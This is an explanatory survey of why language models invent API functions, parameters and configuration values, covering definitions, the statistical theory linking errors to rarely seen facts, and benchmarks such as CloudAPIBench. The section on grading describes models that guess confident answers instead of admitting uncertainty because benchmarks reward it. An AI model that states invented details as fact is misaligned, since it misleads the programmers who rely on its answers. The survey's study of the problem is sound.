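# Invented API details and configuration options in language model answers, and why rare features fare worse than common ones

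## What counts as an invented API detail

Large language models write a lot of working code, but they also write code that refers to things that do not exist, such as a function that no library contains or an option that no program accepts. Researchers call this hallucination, a term borrowed from work on models that generate ordinary prose. Hallucination happens with popular software too, but most often with features that rarely appear in the public code models learn from. Researchers disagree on what counts as a hallucination, and the choice of definition can change a reported rate by a factor of two or, in one recent case, eight.

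### APIs, schemas and how a model writes a name

Programs use libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, and services that run on other companies' computers. An application programming interface, or API, is the set of functions, parameters and return values through which they do so. A function is a named operation, and a parameter is a named input to it. Python's `json.dump` function, for example, writes data to a file in a common text format. The programmer has to supply the data and the file, and can adjust the result through optional parameters. The Python documentation lists `indent`, which controls the layout, `sort_keys`, which puts the entries in order, and seven others. It does not list `pretty`, although `pretty=True` would be a reasonable guess.

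A configuration property is a named setting, in a file or a call, that accepts only certain values or types of value. A program's logging level might accept only `debug`, `info` and `error`. Many APIs and configuration formats come with a schema, a machine-readable list of the names, types and values they accept. The Android development kit, for example, includes an XML file that lists the public classes, methods and constants available to app developers.

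A language model normally writes without such a list. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage of training, in which the model learns the patterns of language and general knowledge from a very large body of text. When someone uses the model, it gives every possible next token a probability, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats. A long function name takes several cycles, each based on how likely a token is to follow the preceding text, and no step checks whether the finished name exists.

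Some assistants can find the real name by searching documentation or opening the installed library, but these tools help only when the model uses them. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models keep different versions of a library apart. It tests them without tools because, the paper argues, a coding agent looks something up only when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge, and it may write hundreds of API calls into a file in a single pass.

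### Six kinds of fault

The most obvious invented detail is a function that never existed. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested models on Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure APIs and checked the answers against the providers' own specifications. One task asked for the latest upgrade details of a "compose deployment" on Azure. The model wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which closely follows the wording of the request, but the real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`.

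A model can invent a parameter for a real function. In the same tests, a model correctly chose Amazon's `complete_lifecycle_action` and gave it four arguments. Three were right, but the fourth, `LifecycleHookToken`, should have been `LifecycleActionToken`. This function is common in public code, so models can make this mistake with common functions too.

Models also invent values. Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Inspector*, asked models to modernize old code from Android apps. An app can specify the type of sound it plays with one of a few constants, such as `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC`. One model wrote `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which is not one of them.

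The old code in that example used `setAudioStreamType`, a method (a function that belongs to a particular type of object). Android's developers have since deprecated it, meaning they tell programmers to stop using it. A model that still recommends it for new code produces a stale detail, a name that was correct when much of the training code was written. Stale details are hard to classify because a deprecated method often still works, and a removed one still works for anyone who has the older version.

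The model's rewrite also contained a transplanted detail, a real name used where it does not belong. It called `setStreamType` on the new object that describes the sound. An older Android audio class has a method of that name, but the new object does not. Models also make this mistake across libraries, giving one library's function a parameter from another library's function.

Finally, a model can choose the wrong function even when every name it writes is real. In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) describe a program that needed the length of a vector. The model used `np.abs`, a function in the numerical library NumPy that returns the absolute value of each number. Python runs the line without an error, but for the vector (−3, 4) the function returns 3 and 4 instead of the length, 5.

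### The perfect debugger

Code can be wrong without containing anything invented, so researchers need a way to tell invention from ordinary error. In *Refusing the Impossible*, a study of how models respond to programming requests that nobody could satisfy, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) propose imagining a perfect debugger and asking whether it could repair the code without changing what the code relies on. If a model writes quicksort, a standard sorting method, and gets one boundary wrong, the debugger only has to move the boundary, so this is an ordinary error. If the model imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, a module that does not exist, the debugger can't make the import work without replacing the module with something else, so this is a hallucination.

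The test works well for whole packages and modules but is less clear for smaller details. If a model writes `json.dump(data, file, pretty=True)`, someone debugging the code could replace `pretty=True` with `indent=4` and keep the same library and function. Whether that changes what the code relies on depends on whether one counts individual parameters or only libraries and functions. Dasu and colleagues also give a formal definition, under which code is hallucinated if it relies on a nonexistent thing, a nonexistent feature of a thing, or an assertion that could never be true. The `pretty` parameter clearly qualifies under that definition.

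This difficulty came up in their own labeling. They used a language model to judge the answers and compared its verdicts with human labels on 138 of them. The two disagreed on eight, for an agreement rate of 94%. In five of the eight, the human label was "correct" and the judge's was "hallucination". Most of the disagreements, they write, concerned answers that used a real package but invented part of its API, such as a `Jose.JWS.sign` method on the real package `jose`, which is the kind of small invented detail that matters most here.

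When a model uses a real function that is wrong for the purpose, Dasu and colleagues call it an error if the function could meet the request under some reading, and a hallucination if the model claims behavior that the function lacks. So `np.abs` alone would probably be an error, and `np.abs` under a comment saying that it computes a vector's length would be a hallucination. They give no rule for deprecated names. A debugger is little help when a program ignores unknown options without warning, because nothing visibly breaks.

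### Two earlier sets of categories

Zhuo and colleagues started from categories that software engineers had developed for human mistakes. They took Python and Java code from GitHub, hid either the name of a method or its arguments, and had three coding models fill the gap. They then labeled thousands of the failures by hand, under four headings:

- intent misuse, where the model picks a real API that does not suit the task
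- hallucination, where it makes up a method or parameter
- missing item, where it leaves out something the API requires
- redundancy, where it adds a call or an argument that serves no purpose

The first heading covers the `np.abs` case, which the debugger test does not fully settle. The written definition of the hallucination heading also includes items that exist but are "not required for the task". Zhuo and colleagues deliberately left out a heading for stale details, because an isolated snippet does not show which version of a library its author had installed.

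In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead define a hallucination as an explicit conflict between the code and an established fact, which may come from the user's request, the surrounding code or knowledge of the world. In their example, the task defines a number sequence and shows 3 as its second entry. One program sets the second entry to 1, which they call a hallucination because it contradicts the request. Another starts the sequence correctly but later tries to read an entry it has not yet computed, which they call a reasoning error.

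Under the debugger test, both programs seem to be ordinary errors, because correcting one number fixes the first. This is uncertain because Dasu and colleagues elsewhere give a plausible but wrong constant as an example of hallucination.

Liu and colleagues examined 3,120 programs and found 1,212 hallucinated passages. Conflicts with the request made up 39.6% of them. Another 16.9% were variables that the program never defined, and 6.6% were useless statements, which may be harmless. Only 26.0% concerned knowledge of a library or of the user's project. Counting all 1,212 as invented API details would overstate the problem roughly fourfold, and probably by more, because that last group also includes mistakes about the project.

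### How the definition changes the numbers

The table shows where each of the six faults ends up in three of these studies.

| Fault | Jain and colleagues | Cipollone and colleagues | Zhuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function that never existed | invalid call | unknown | hallucination |
| Invented parameter | invalid call | unknown | hallucination |
| Invalid value | passes if the parameter name is right | not checked | hallucination |
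| Stale detail | invalid call, unless the API still accepts it | anachronistic | left out |
| Detail transplanted from another library | invalid call | unknown | hallucination |
| Real function, wrong purpose | invalid call | invalid | intent misuse |

Even the word "invalid" means different things in different papers. Jain and colleagues apply it to any call that fails their check, including calls to functions that never existed, while Cipollone and colleagues reserve it for functions that exist but are the wrong ones.

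Jain and colleagues check each call a model writes against a dummy copy of the target function that has the right parameters. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the test in 2024, failed on 61% of calls to the rarest functions. Of these failures, 53% named a function that does not exist, or 33% of all the calls. Another 34% of the failures used the right function with the wrong arguments. This type includes calls that omit a required argument but invent nothing. The remaining 13% used a real function that does a different job. The hallucination rate in this experiment is therefore 61%, 33% or something in between, depending on the definition.

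The gap is wider for a more recent model. Cipollone and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, descriptions of NumPy functions and asked for their names. On functions that NumPy had added, changed or withdrawn over the versions covered, 87.2% of the answers were right. Another 11.1% named a real but incorrect function, 0.2% named one from a different version, and 1.5% named one that had never existed. The reported error rate would therefore be 12.8% if a study counted every wrong answer, but 1.5% if it counted only inventions.

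The figure is higher for parameters. When GPT-5.5 had to list from memory all the parameters of functions whose parameter lists had changed, 6.1% of those it gave for NumPy had never appeared in any version covered. For SciPy, a related scientific library, the share was 16.2%. Some of these may still work, because some Python functions, such as `json.dump`, have a catch-all that accepts any extra named argument, even if it isn't on the official list.

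Other researchers use definitions that are wider or narrower still. Tileria and colleagues count only symbols that are missing from the API's documentation, and classify a wrong but real constant as misuse. Of 51 Android updates they requested from Codestral, an open-weight coding model, 36 were unusable, but only 21 contained a hallucination by their definition. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, include code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed, and also data of the wrong type. They report non-existent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses from models including GPT-4 and Claude 3. They measure this by counting four types of Python error message. One of these, the type error, also appears when a program tries to add a number to text, so their count can include ordinary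 mistakes. Work by Agarwal and others, cited by Liu and colleagues, goes furthest and treats any defect in generated code, including security holes, as a hallucination.

A hallucination rate depends on its denominator as well as on how hallucination is defined. In the Python tests of Zhuo and colleagues, hallucination accounts for 29.4% of the method names that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, got wrong, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.5. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reproduced the original programmer's choice 85.4% of the time, so hallucinated names made up about 4% of all the method names it wrote in that test.

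## Statistical theory of why rare facts are guessed

Models invent details more often for rare features than for common ones, and the leading theoretical explanation is statistical. It concerns facts in general, and its standard example is a person's birthday. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved that a model that predicts its training text well must sometimes state falsehoods, and tied the rate to how many facts appear in that text only once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know", and offered a reason why later training fails to remove the problem. A revised version of the 2025 paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

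### From writing an answer to judging one

The proof compares writing a valid response with judging whether a given response is valid. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible responses into valid responses and errors. They assume that the training text contains no errors, which favors the model. In the judging task, half of the items come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are random errors.

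Any language model can take this test, because it gives every response a probability. If E is the number of possible errors, the rule is to accept a response when the model's probability for it is above 1/E and to reject it otherwise. The two error rates then obey this inequality, where V is the number of valid responses:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. δ is the difference between how often the model writes responses above the threshold and how often such responses occur in real text.

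The rule can misjudge an item in two ways, and each implies that the model writes errors. If the rule accepts an error, the model gave that error a probability above 1/E, so it writes such errors at least as often as they appear in the random half of the test. If the rule rejects a valid response, some real text lies below the threshold. A calibrated model writes responses from below the threshold as often as they occur in real text. At most V/E of its output can be valid text from that region, so the rest of what it writes there is wrong. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the test counts for half of the judging error rate.

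Ordinary training tends to make δ small. If a model wrote its high-probability responses too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training is designed to find such improvements. This applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. OpenAI's measurements showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

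The inequality sets no lower bound on the error rate when correct and incorrect outputs are easy to tell apart. Models rarely misspell words, for example, because correct spelling follows patterns that a good model learns. The lower bound is high when nothing in the training data distinguishes a true statement from a false one.

### Arbitrary facts and the singleton rate

Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. Under their strict definition, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of equally likely answers, and knowing the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another. Each answer can be written in only one way, and the training text may sometimes contain "I don't know" instead. Birthdays come close to fitting this definition, with 364 wrong dates for every right one.

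For arbitrary facts, the floor depends on the singleton rate. A singleton is a question that appears exactly once in the training data with an answer other than "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples including repeats. The *Nature* paper's informal definition, "fraction of training facts that appear exactly once", is easy to misread as a share of the distinct facts, which can be a very different number.

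With at least 99% probability, any training method that sees N examples produces a model for which

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the number of wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the floor is nearly as high as it could be. A calibrated model exists whose error rate exceeds the singleton rate by at most 13/√N.

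The singleton rate estimates how often the next example from the same source will raise a question that the training data never answered. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It works because, when one example is removed from the training data at random, the remaining examples fail to cover its question only if that example was a singleton.

### An example with configuration options

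Suppose that 10,000 passages in the training data each state the default value of some configuration option. Of these, 1,500 each concern an option that no other passage mentions, and the other 8,500 concern 500 better-known options. The singleton rate is measured over passages, so it is 1,500/10,000, or 15%. Dividing by the 2,000 distinct options would wrongly give 75%.

If users ask about options in the same proportions as the passages mention them, about 15% of their questions will concern options that are absent from the training text. A calibrated base model will answer many of these questions with a definite value, as the training text does, and if there are many possible values, nearly all of those answers will be wrong.

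The 15% estimate reflects questions about unseen options, not the 1,500 singletons themselves. A model that had memorized every passage would get all the singletons right and still fail on the unseen options. The estimate also applies only to the same mix of questions. A test with one question about every option in a manual would include far more rare options than users' questions do, and the error rate could be much higher. The estimate doesn't cover assistants that look up the answer.

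The theorem's correction terms can cancel its guarantee. With 10,000 examples, the term that contains N is about 90 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 10 million examples and the same 15% singleton rate, that term falls to about 4 points. If every option also had at least 100 plausible wrong values, the guaranteed error rate would be about 9%, less any miscalibration. An on/off setting has only one wrong value, so the term that depends on the number of wrong values exceeds 100% by itself, and the theorem again guarantees nothing. A guess about an on/off setting is right half the time, so a calibrated model could bring its error rate down to about 8%.

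The 2024 bound, which does not cover questions or "I don't know" answers, has a smaller correction for sample size, only 7 points for 10,000 examples. But it also subtracts 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible falsehoods. In this example, it would give a guarantee only if falsehoods outnumbered facts by more than about 3,750 to 1. Such a ratio is plausible for long names but not for settings with only a few permitted values.

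### How arbitrary API details are

Function and parameter names don't fit the definition well, because programmers follow conventions. Someone who knows that a library has `create_user`, `delete_user` and `create_group` can guess `delete_group` without having seen it. A model can do the same, so its error rate on unseen names may fall below the singleton rate.

The same conventions make wrong names look right. The invented Azure function `get_latest_upgrade_details` has the form of a normal Azure function name, so nothing in its wording shows that it doesn't exist. In the validity test, conventions rule out most random strings but leave a smaller group of well-formed names that are hard to tell apart.

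*Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) shows both effects on a small scale. It trained BERT, an early language model, on artificial facts, most of which followed a group pattern. When each fact appeared once, the model recalled all of those that fitted the pattern but only about 80% of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times, the model learned them perfectly, but its accuracy on the regular facts fell to about 90% because the two kinds competed for limited capacity. An API function with an irregular name is like one of these exceptions.

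Frequent pairings can mislead a model in a similar way. In an experiment with invented biographies, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) varied how often an institution appeared with each of two people. Models leaned more toward the wrong person when the question mentioned an institution that had appeared with that person more often in training. The effect was about ten times as strong in a Ministral model as in a Llama model. This may help explain transplanted parameters, since a model could associate a parameter with a task because a more popular library uses it for that task. However, the experiment involved no code.

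Defaults and permitted values are closer to arbitrary facts. A timeout might be 10, 30 or 60 seconds by default, and you can't tell which from its name. Values with descriptive names are less arbitrary because they follow conventions, as functions do. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for questions where the model must choose from a short list that doesn't include "I don't know". This bound doesn't require the model to be calibrated. With two choices, the model's error rate when answering is at least the lowest error rate that any model of the same type could achieve when judging whether answers are correct.

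The theory has difficulty explaining invented details of public APIs, because most of these APIs have documentation that other sites copy and tutorials quote. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a base model to invent the titles of research articles, since publications tend to appear in many reference lists and indexes. They suggest limited model capacity as one other possible cause. The same reasoning probably applies to an option in a widely copied manual, but it doesn't apply to a company's internal API or a parameter that appeared after the training data ended. More data won't necessarily eliminate facts that appear only once, because in many collections the share of such items stays constant as the collection grows.

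### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. "Monofact" is Kalai and Vempala's term for a fact that appears once. The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. Each example came from the film database IMDb and listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. A model trained on 10,000 examples, then generated 10,000 of its own. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The 50% share of false statements is compatible with the theory because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it.

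Miao and Kearns then trained four small, older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower rates, the models again made fewer false statements, and they also learned faster.

To test the role of calibration, the researchers kept the singleton rate fixed and made the models overconfident about a few facts. With a singleton rate of 27.65%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each near the end of training. The smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%.

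The experiments support the predicted direction, but Miao and Kearns found that effect sizes varied too much between models to use the bound as a formula. The 40% reduction was in statements that the model produced unprompted. When the researchers asked the T5 model for a particular person's details, which is closer to asking for the name of an option, its accuracy was roughly the same as before the repetition.

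### How many times a model must see a fact

The theory distinguishes facts that appear in the training data from facts that don't, but real models improve gradually as a fact becomes more common, and one appearance is often not enough. In the BERT experiments, accuracy was close to zero for facts that appeared fewer than 15 times and about 80% for those that appeared 100 times. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the training data of models with 360 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over the first 300 appearances and leveled off at around 1,000.

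In other experiments, models needed far fewer exposures. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023), most models could reproduce ordinary sentences almost perfectly after seeing them three times. But repeating a sentence is easier than answering a question about a fact that many different sentences have expressed. Programmers usually need models to do the latter, because they describe what they want in their own words.

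Studies of natural training data find the same gradual rise. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) used OLMo, a model with public training data. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of recalling it was 0.93. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) tested recall of the details of 100 research articles, a case in which Kalai and Vempala saw no need for models to invent answers. Accuracy rose with the number of times an article had been cited, up to roughly 1,100 citations.

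The pattern persists in recent models. *KoAGE* (2026) tested five models from 2025 and 2026 on new Korean words. Accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a word's mentions, and by another 3.5 points for each year the word had been in use. For code, *HalluHard* (2026) found that every model tested had the fewest hallucinations in Python, and suggests that this may be because models have less knowledge of niche subjects.

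None of these figures gives a safe number of appearances for an API parameter. Counts can also mislead, because a text may mention a thing without stating the relevant fact about it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests this may be why facts seem to need more repetitions in natural text than in artificial data. Likewise, `json.dump` appears in many programs, but most calls omit most of its optional parameters, so a popular function can have parameters that a model has rarely seen.

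### Limited memory and failed recall

A model may get a rare fact wrong because it has too little room to store it. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied an idealized model that has seen all the true facts and only has to recognize them among a vast number of false alternatives. With limited memory, the most efficient strategy is to accept every true fact with high confidence and to accept some false ones with the same confidence. Each extra bit of memory per fact halves the share of false alternatives the model accepts, so five bits would leave about 3%. Refusing low-confidence answers doesn't help, because the model is as confident in these false answers as in the true ones.

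Guo and Li also tested whether familiar patterns reduce the amount of information a model needs. They trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, to recognize 10,000 real book numbers (ISBNs) and, separately, 10,000 random 13-digit numbers. The false ISBNs had realistic publisher prefixes, much as an invented function name often has the right prefix. In both cases the models needed 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum. The patterns in the ISBNs didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

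Another objection is that large models have stored many rare facts but fail to retrieve them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original text preceding it, and as recalled if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which reversed the direction of the fact.

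Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. But when it answered without reasoning first, it recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning before answering raised recall of the rare facts by 20.1 points and of the popular ones by 11.3. A wrong answer about a rare fact is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned it.

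Whether this applies to APIs is uncertain. Model developers probably give Wikipedia special weight in training, and page views measure readership rather than frequency in the training data. An option in one project's manual may be far rarer than anything in this test. Measuring confidence inside models can help distinguish missing knowledge from failed recall.

### Whether a model could avoid guessing

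The theorems apply to calibrated base models, so they don't show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that answers questions from a database or with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text.

Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that produces any statement outside its training data will, with high probability, have some chance of producing a false one. More training data doesn't remove this risk as long as the model still produces statements outside it. One assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Naming conventions violate it because they make some unseen names much better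 guesses than others. The result applies more directly to permitted values that follow no pattern.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers train a base model further before releasing it, and this could teach it to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage that. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of guessing an option's name correctly, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

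Published scores show this effect. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research for general readers, compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. Even so, o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, 24% to 22%.

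Kalai and colleagues propose stating in the question itself how many points a wrong answer loses. If the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident, a wrong answer loses three points. The guess at 30% confidence would then have an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8, and abstaining would be better. For a required confidence t, the penalty is t/(1 − t).

The *Nature* version tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. On ordinary SimpleQA questions, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty, including zero, where the models used it to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.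 Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three or nine points, which is worse than never answering.

Kalai and colleagues argue that search won't make abstaining unnecessary, because models are still rewarded for guessing whenever a search fails. OpenAI adds that some questions have no available answer. That point is weaker for public APIs, where a schema or the source code usually shows whether a name exists, but stronger when a user asks for a feature that the software doesn't have.

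The argument about incentives also applies to code benchmarks, even though a call to a nonexistent function usually crashes the program. SWE-bench, one of the nine benchmarks, runs software tests on each proposed change. A model that stops to say it doesn't know the function's name also fails those tests, so it loses nothing by guessing. However, the argument doesn't establish how much of the guessing in current models comes from grading. The experiment with the four models involved no training, so it shows which scoring rules favor a safeguard, but not whether different rules during development would have produced models that guess less.

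## Benchmarks that record how common each API is

Most of the experiments on rare facts used biographies, film credits or encyclopedia entries. To test whether models also do worse on rare APIs, researchers need to know how often each API occurs in the training data, but few benchmarks record this. The most direct test is CloudAPIBench, a set of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure tasks that Jain and colleagues published in 2024. The best model they tested wrote valid calls in 94% of the tasks with common functions but 39% of those with rare ones.

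### How CloudAPIBench works

Programmers use a few functions all the time and most functions hardly at all. *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* (2026) describes this pattern in Java, where general-purpose methods such as `List.add` appear in many kinds of programs and library-specific methods appear in far fewer. A random sample of real code would contain few rare functions, so Jain and colleagues chose functions based on how often they are used.

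They counted each function's occurrences in The Stack v2, one of the largest public collections of code for training language models. They searched only files that import the provider's library or have a word such as `aws` or `azure` in their path, and counted every call or definition that used the function's name. Functions with 0 to 10 occurrences went into the low band, those with 11 to 100 into the medium band, and those with 101 or more into the high band.

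The benchmark has 622 Python tasks. Each is a short, unfinished program that imports the library, sets up a connection to the service, describes the next step in a comment and stops just before the call. One comment reads "Add a user to an IAM group", and the correct function is `add_user_to_group`, which is in the high band. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the comments from the official descriptions, so models could not have memorized the tasks from public code. A function can appear in up to three tasks, each with a different comment.

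A call is valid if Python can match its arguments to a stub, or dummy copy, of the real function. The call must include every mandatory argument and no unknown ones. If several functions could do the job, any of them counts. The test does not run the code or check the arguments' values.

### Results by frequency

The table shows the share of valid calls for four of the 12 models, along with their scores on HumanEval, an older test of general coding ability in which models write short Python functions.

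| Model | Rare (0–10) | Medium (11–100) | Common (101 or more) | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.58% | 78.67% | 93.66% | 90.20% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 34.83% | 70.00% | 90.24% | 52.45% |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 13.48% | 52.00% | 88.78% | 45.83% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 11.61% | 37.33% | 84.39% | 31.44% |

All 12 models did best on common functions and worst on rare ones. General coding ability poorly predicted how well they did on rare functions. GPT-4o solved far more HumanEval problems than DeepSeekCoder-33B but scored less than four points higher on rare functions. StarCoder2-3B solved only about a third as many HumanEval problems as GPT-4o but came within ten points of it on common functions.

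Larger models usually did better on rare functions. Within the DeepSeekCoder family, the share of valid calls rose from 5% in the smallest model to 35% in the largest. But StarCoder2's 7-billion-parameter version did slightly worse on rare functions than its 3-billion-parameter version.

The percentages imply that the benchmark has 205 high-frequency tasks, 150 medium and 267 low. The margin of error on 267 tasks is about 6 points, or somewhat more because some tasks share a function, so chance can't explain GPT-4o's 55-point gap. GPT-4o's overall score of 66% is a poor guide to everyday use because 43% of the tasks involve rare functions, and someone who mostly uses common functions would see fewer errors.

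### What went wrong with rare functions

GPT-4o failed on 164 of the 267 low-frequency tasks. It invented a function name in 87 of them, called the right function with the wrong arguments in 55, and used a real function that does a different job in 22. The headline failure rate of 61% includes all three kinds of failure; invented names occurred in 33% of the tasks.

Jain and colleagues published the same breakdown for the largest model in each of the other four families. Invented names made up 53% to 59% of the failures in each of the five models, so the better models failed less often but in much the same ways. CodeGemma-7B, the weakest of the five, invented a name in 47% of its low-frequency calls.

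There is no such breakdown for the other two bands, but GPT-4o failed on only 13 of the 205 high-frequency tasks and 32 of the 150 medium-frequency ones. Even if all of those failures were invented names, the rates would be 6% and 21%, compared with 33% for rare functions. So GPT-4o invented names more often when functions were rare.

### Whether rarity is the cause

The frequency counts are approximate because they go by name. Many AWS services have a function called `list_tags_for_resource`, for example, and a count by name combines them. A rarely used function with a common name could therefore end up in the high band. Such mistakes probably make the gap between bands look smaller than it is. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their counting is "far from perfect" but argue that the results match expectations. That is a weak defense, because the link between frequency and errors is what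 the benchmark is supposed to test.

The Stack v2 is also only a stand-in for the training data of most of these models, including GPT-4o, but StarCoder2's developers did train it on The Stack v2. The largest StarCoder2 model shows the same decline, from 89% on common functions to 57% and then 25% on rarer ones, so the choice of dataset for counting functions doesn't explain the result.

Rare functions might also be harder to call. To limit this problem, Jain and colleagues chose functions with a similar spread of required arguments in each band. They did not report controlling for the length of the names or for how closely each name matches its comment. The name `add_user_to_group` nearly repeats its comment, whereas `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress` would be hard to guess from a request for the latest upgrade details. But some rare functions have obvious names too, such as `send_dtmf_tones`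 in the low band, whose comment is an instruction to send DTMF tones.

A study of Java suggests that API popularity and answer length are hard to separate. In *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) asked three models to recommend up to five methods for each of 2,397 classes in Java's standard library. They measured a method's popularity by counting the GitHub repositories that import its package. When ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered correctly, about 50,000 repositories on average imported the package, compared with about 17,000 when it answered incorrectly. Its wrong answers were also longer, at 75 characters compared with 62.

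In the same study, length and popularity were moderately correlated, at 0.44 to 0.51. A program trained to predict ChatGPT's wrong answers gave the two similar weight, which suggests that popularity matters apart from length. But Wu and colleagues did not compare popular and unpopular methods of the same length. Their 58% error rate for ChatGPT also includes answers in the wrong format. In a sample of 384 wrong answers, about half contained an invented method, such as `createCompatibleGraphics`, which resembles the real Java method `createCompatibleImage`.

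Another complication is that a function can be rare simply because it is new. One of Jain and colleagues' examples of a rare function is a recent addition to AWS. The low band also combines functions that never appear in The Stack v2 with functions that appear up to ten times, and the paper doesn't report them separately. CloudAPIBench therefore can't be used to test the singleton theorem, which depends on the difference between facts that appear once and facts that don't appear at all.

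The benchmark shows only a correlation, since common functions also tend to be older, better documented and more widely discussed. The experiments with artificial facts provide evidence that frequency itself matters, because researchers controlled how often a model saw each fact. In CloudAPIBench, StarCoder2-3B wrote more than twice as many valid calls when the prompt contained the right function's specification, which also points to missing knowledge. The model could write most of the calls once it had the details, so their complexity is unlikely to be the main cause of its errors.

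### Private code

Functions in a company's internal software are the extreme case of rarity because they normally don't appear in public training data. A model can only guess their names from the surrounding code and general conventions. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, measured the effect in an internal project at Huawei. They gave two CodeLlama and two DeepSeek-Coder models 100 snippets that call outside libraries and 100 that call the project's own functions. On average, the models hallucinated 12.75% of the library calls and 85.25% of the project-specific ones. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones.

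For example, a class called `Reaction` in a public Java project has a method `setReact`, which records whether a character will react to something. CodeLlama-7B called the method for reading that value `getReact`, the conventional name, but the programmer had called it `willReact`.

The Huawei figures are close to the CloudAPIBench results for DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, which both studies tested. On CloudAPIBench, the model failed 11% of the high-frequency tasks and 87% of the low-frequency ones. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the tasks and grading differed. Chen and colleagues count misused functions and wrong arguments as hallucinations, so the 85% includes errors other than invented names.

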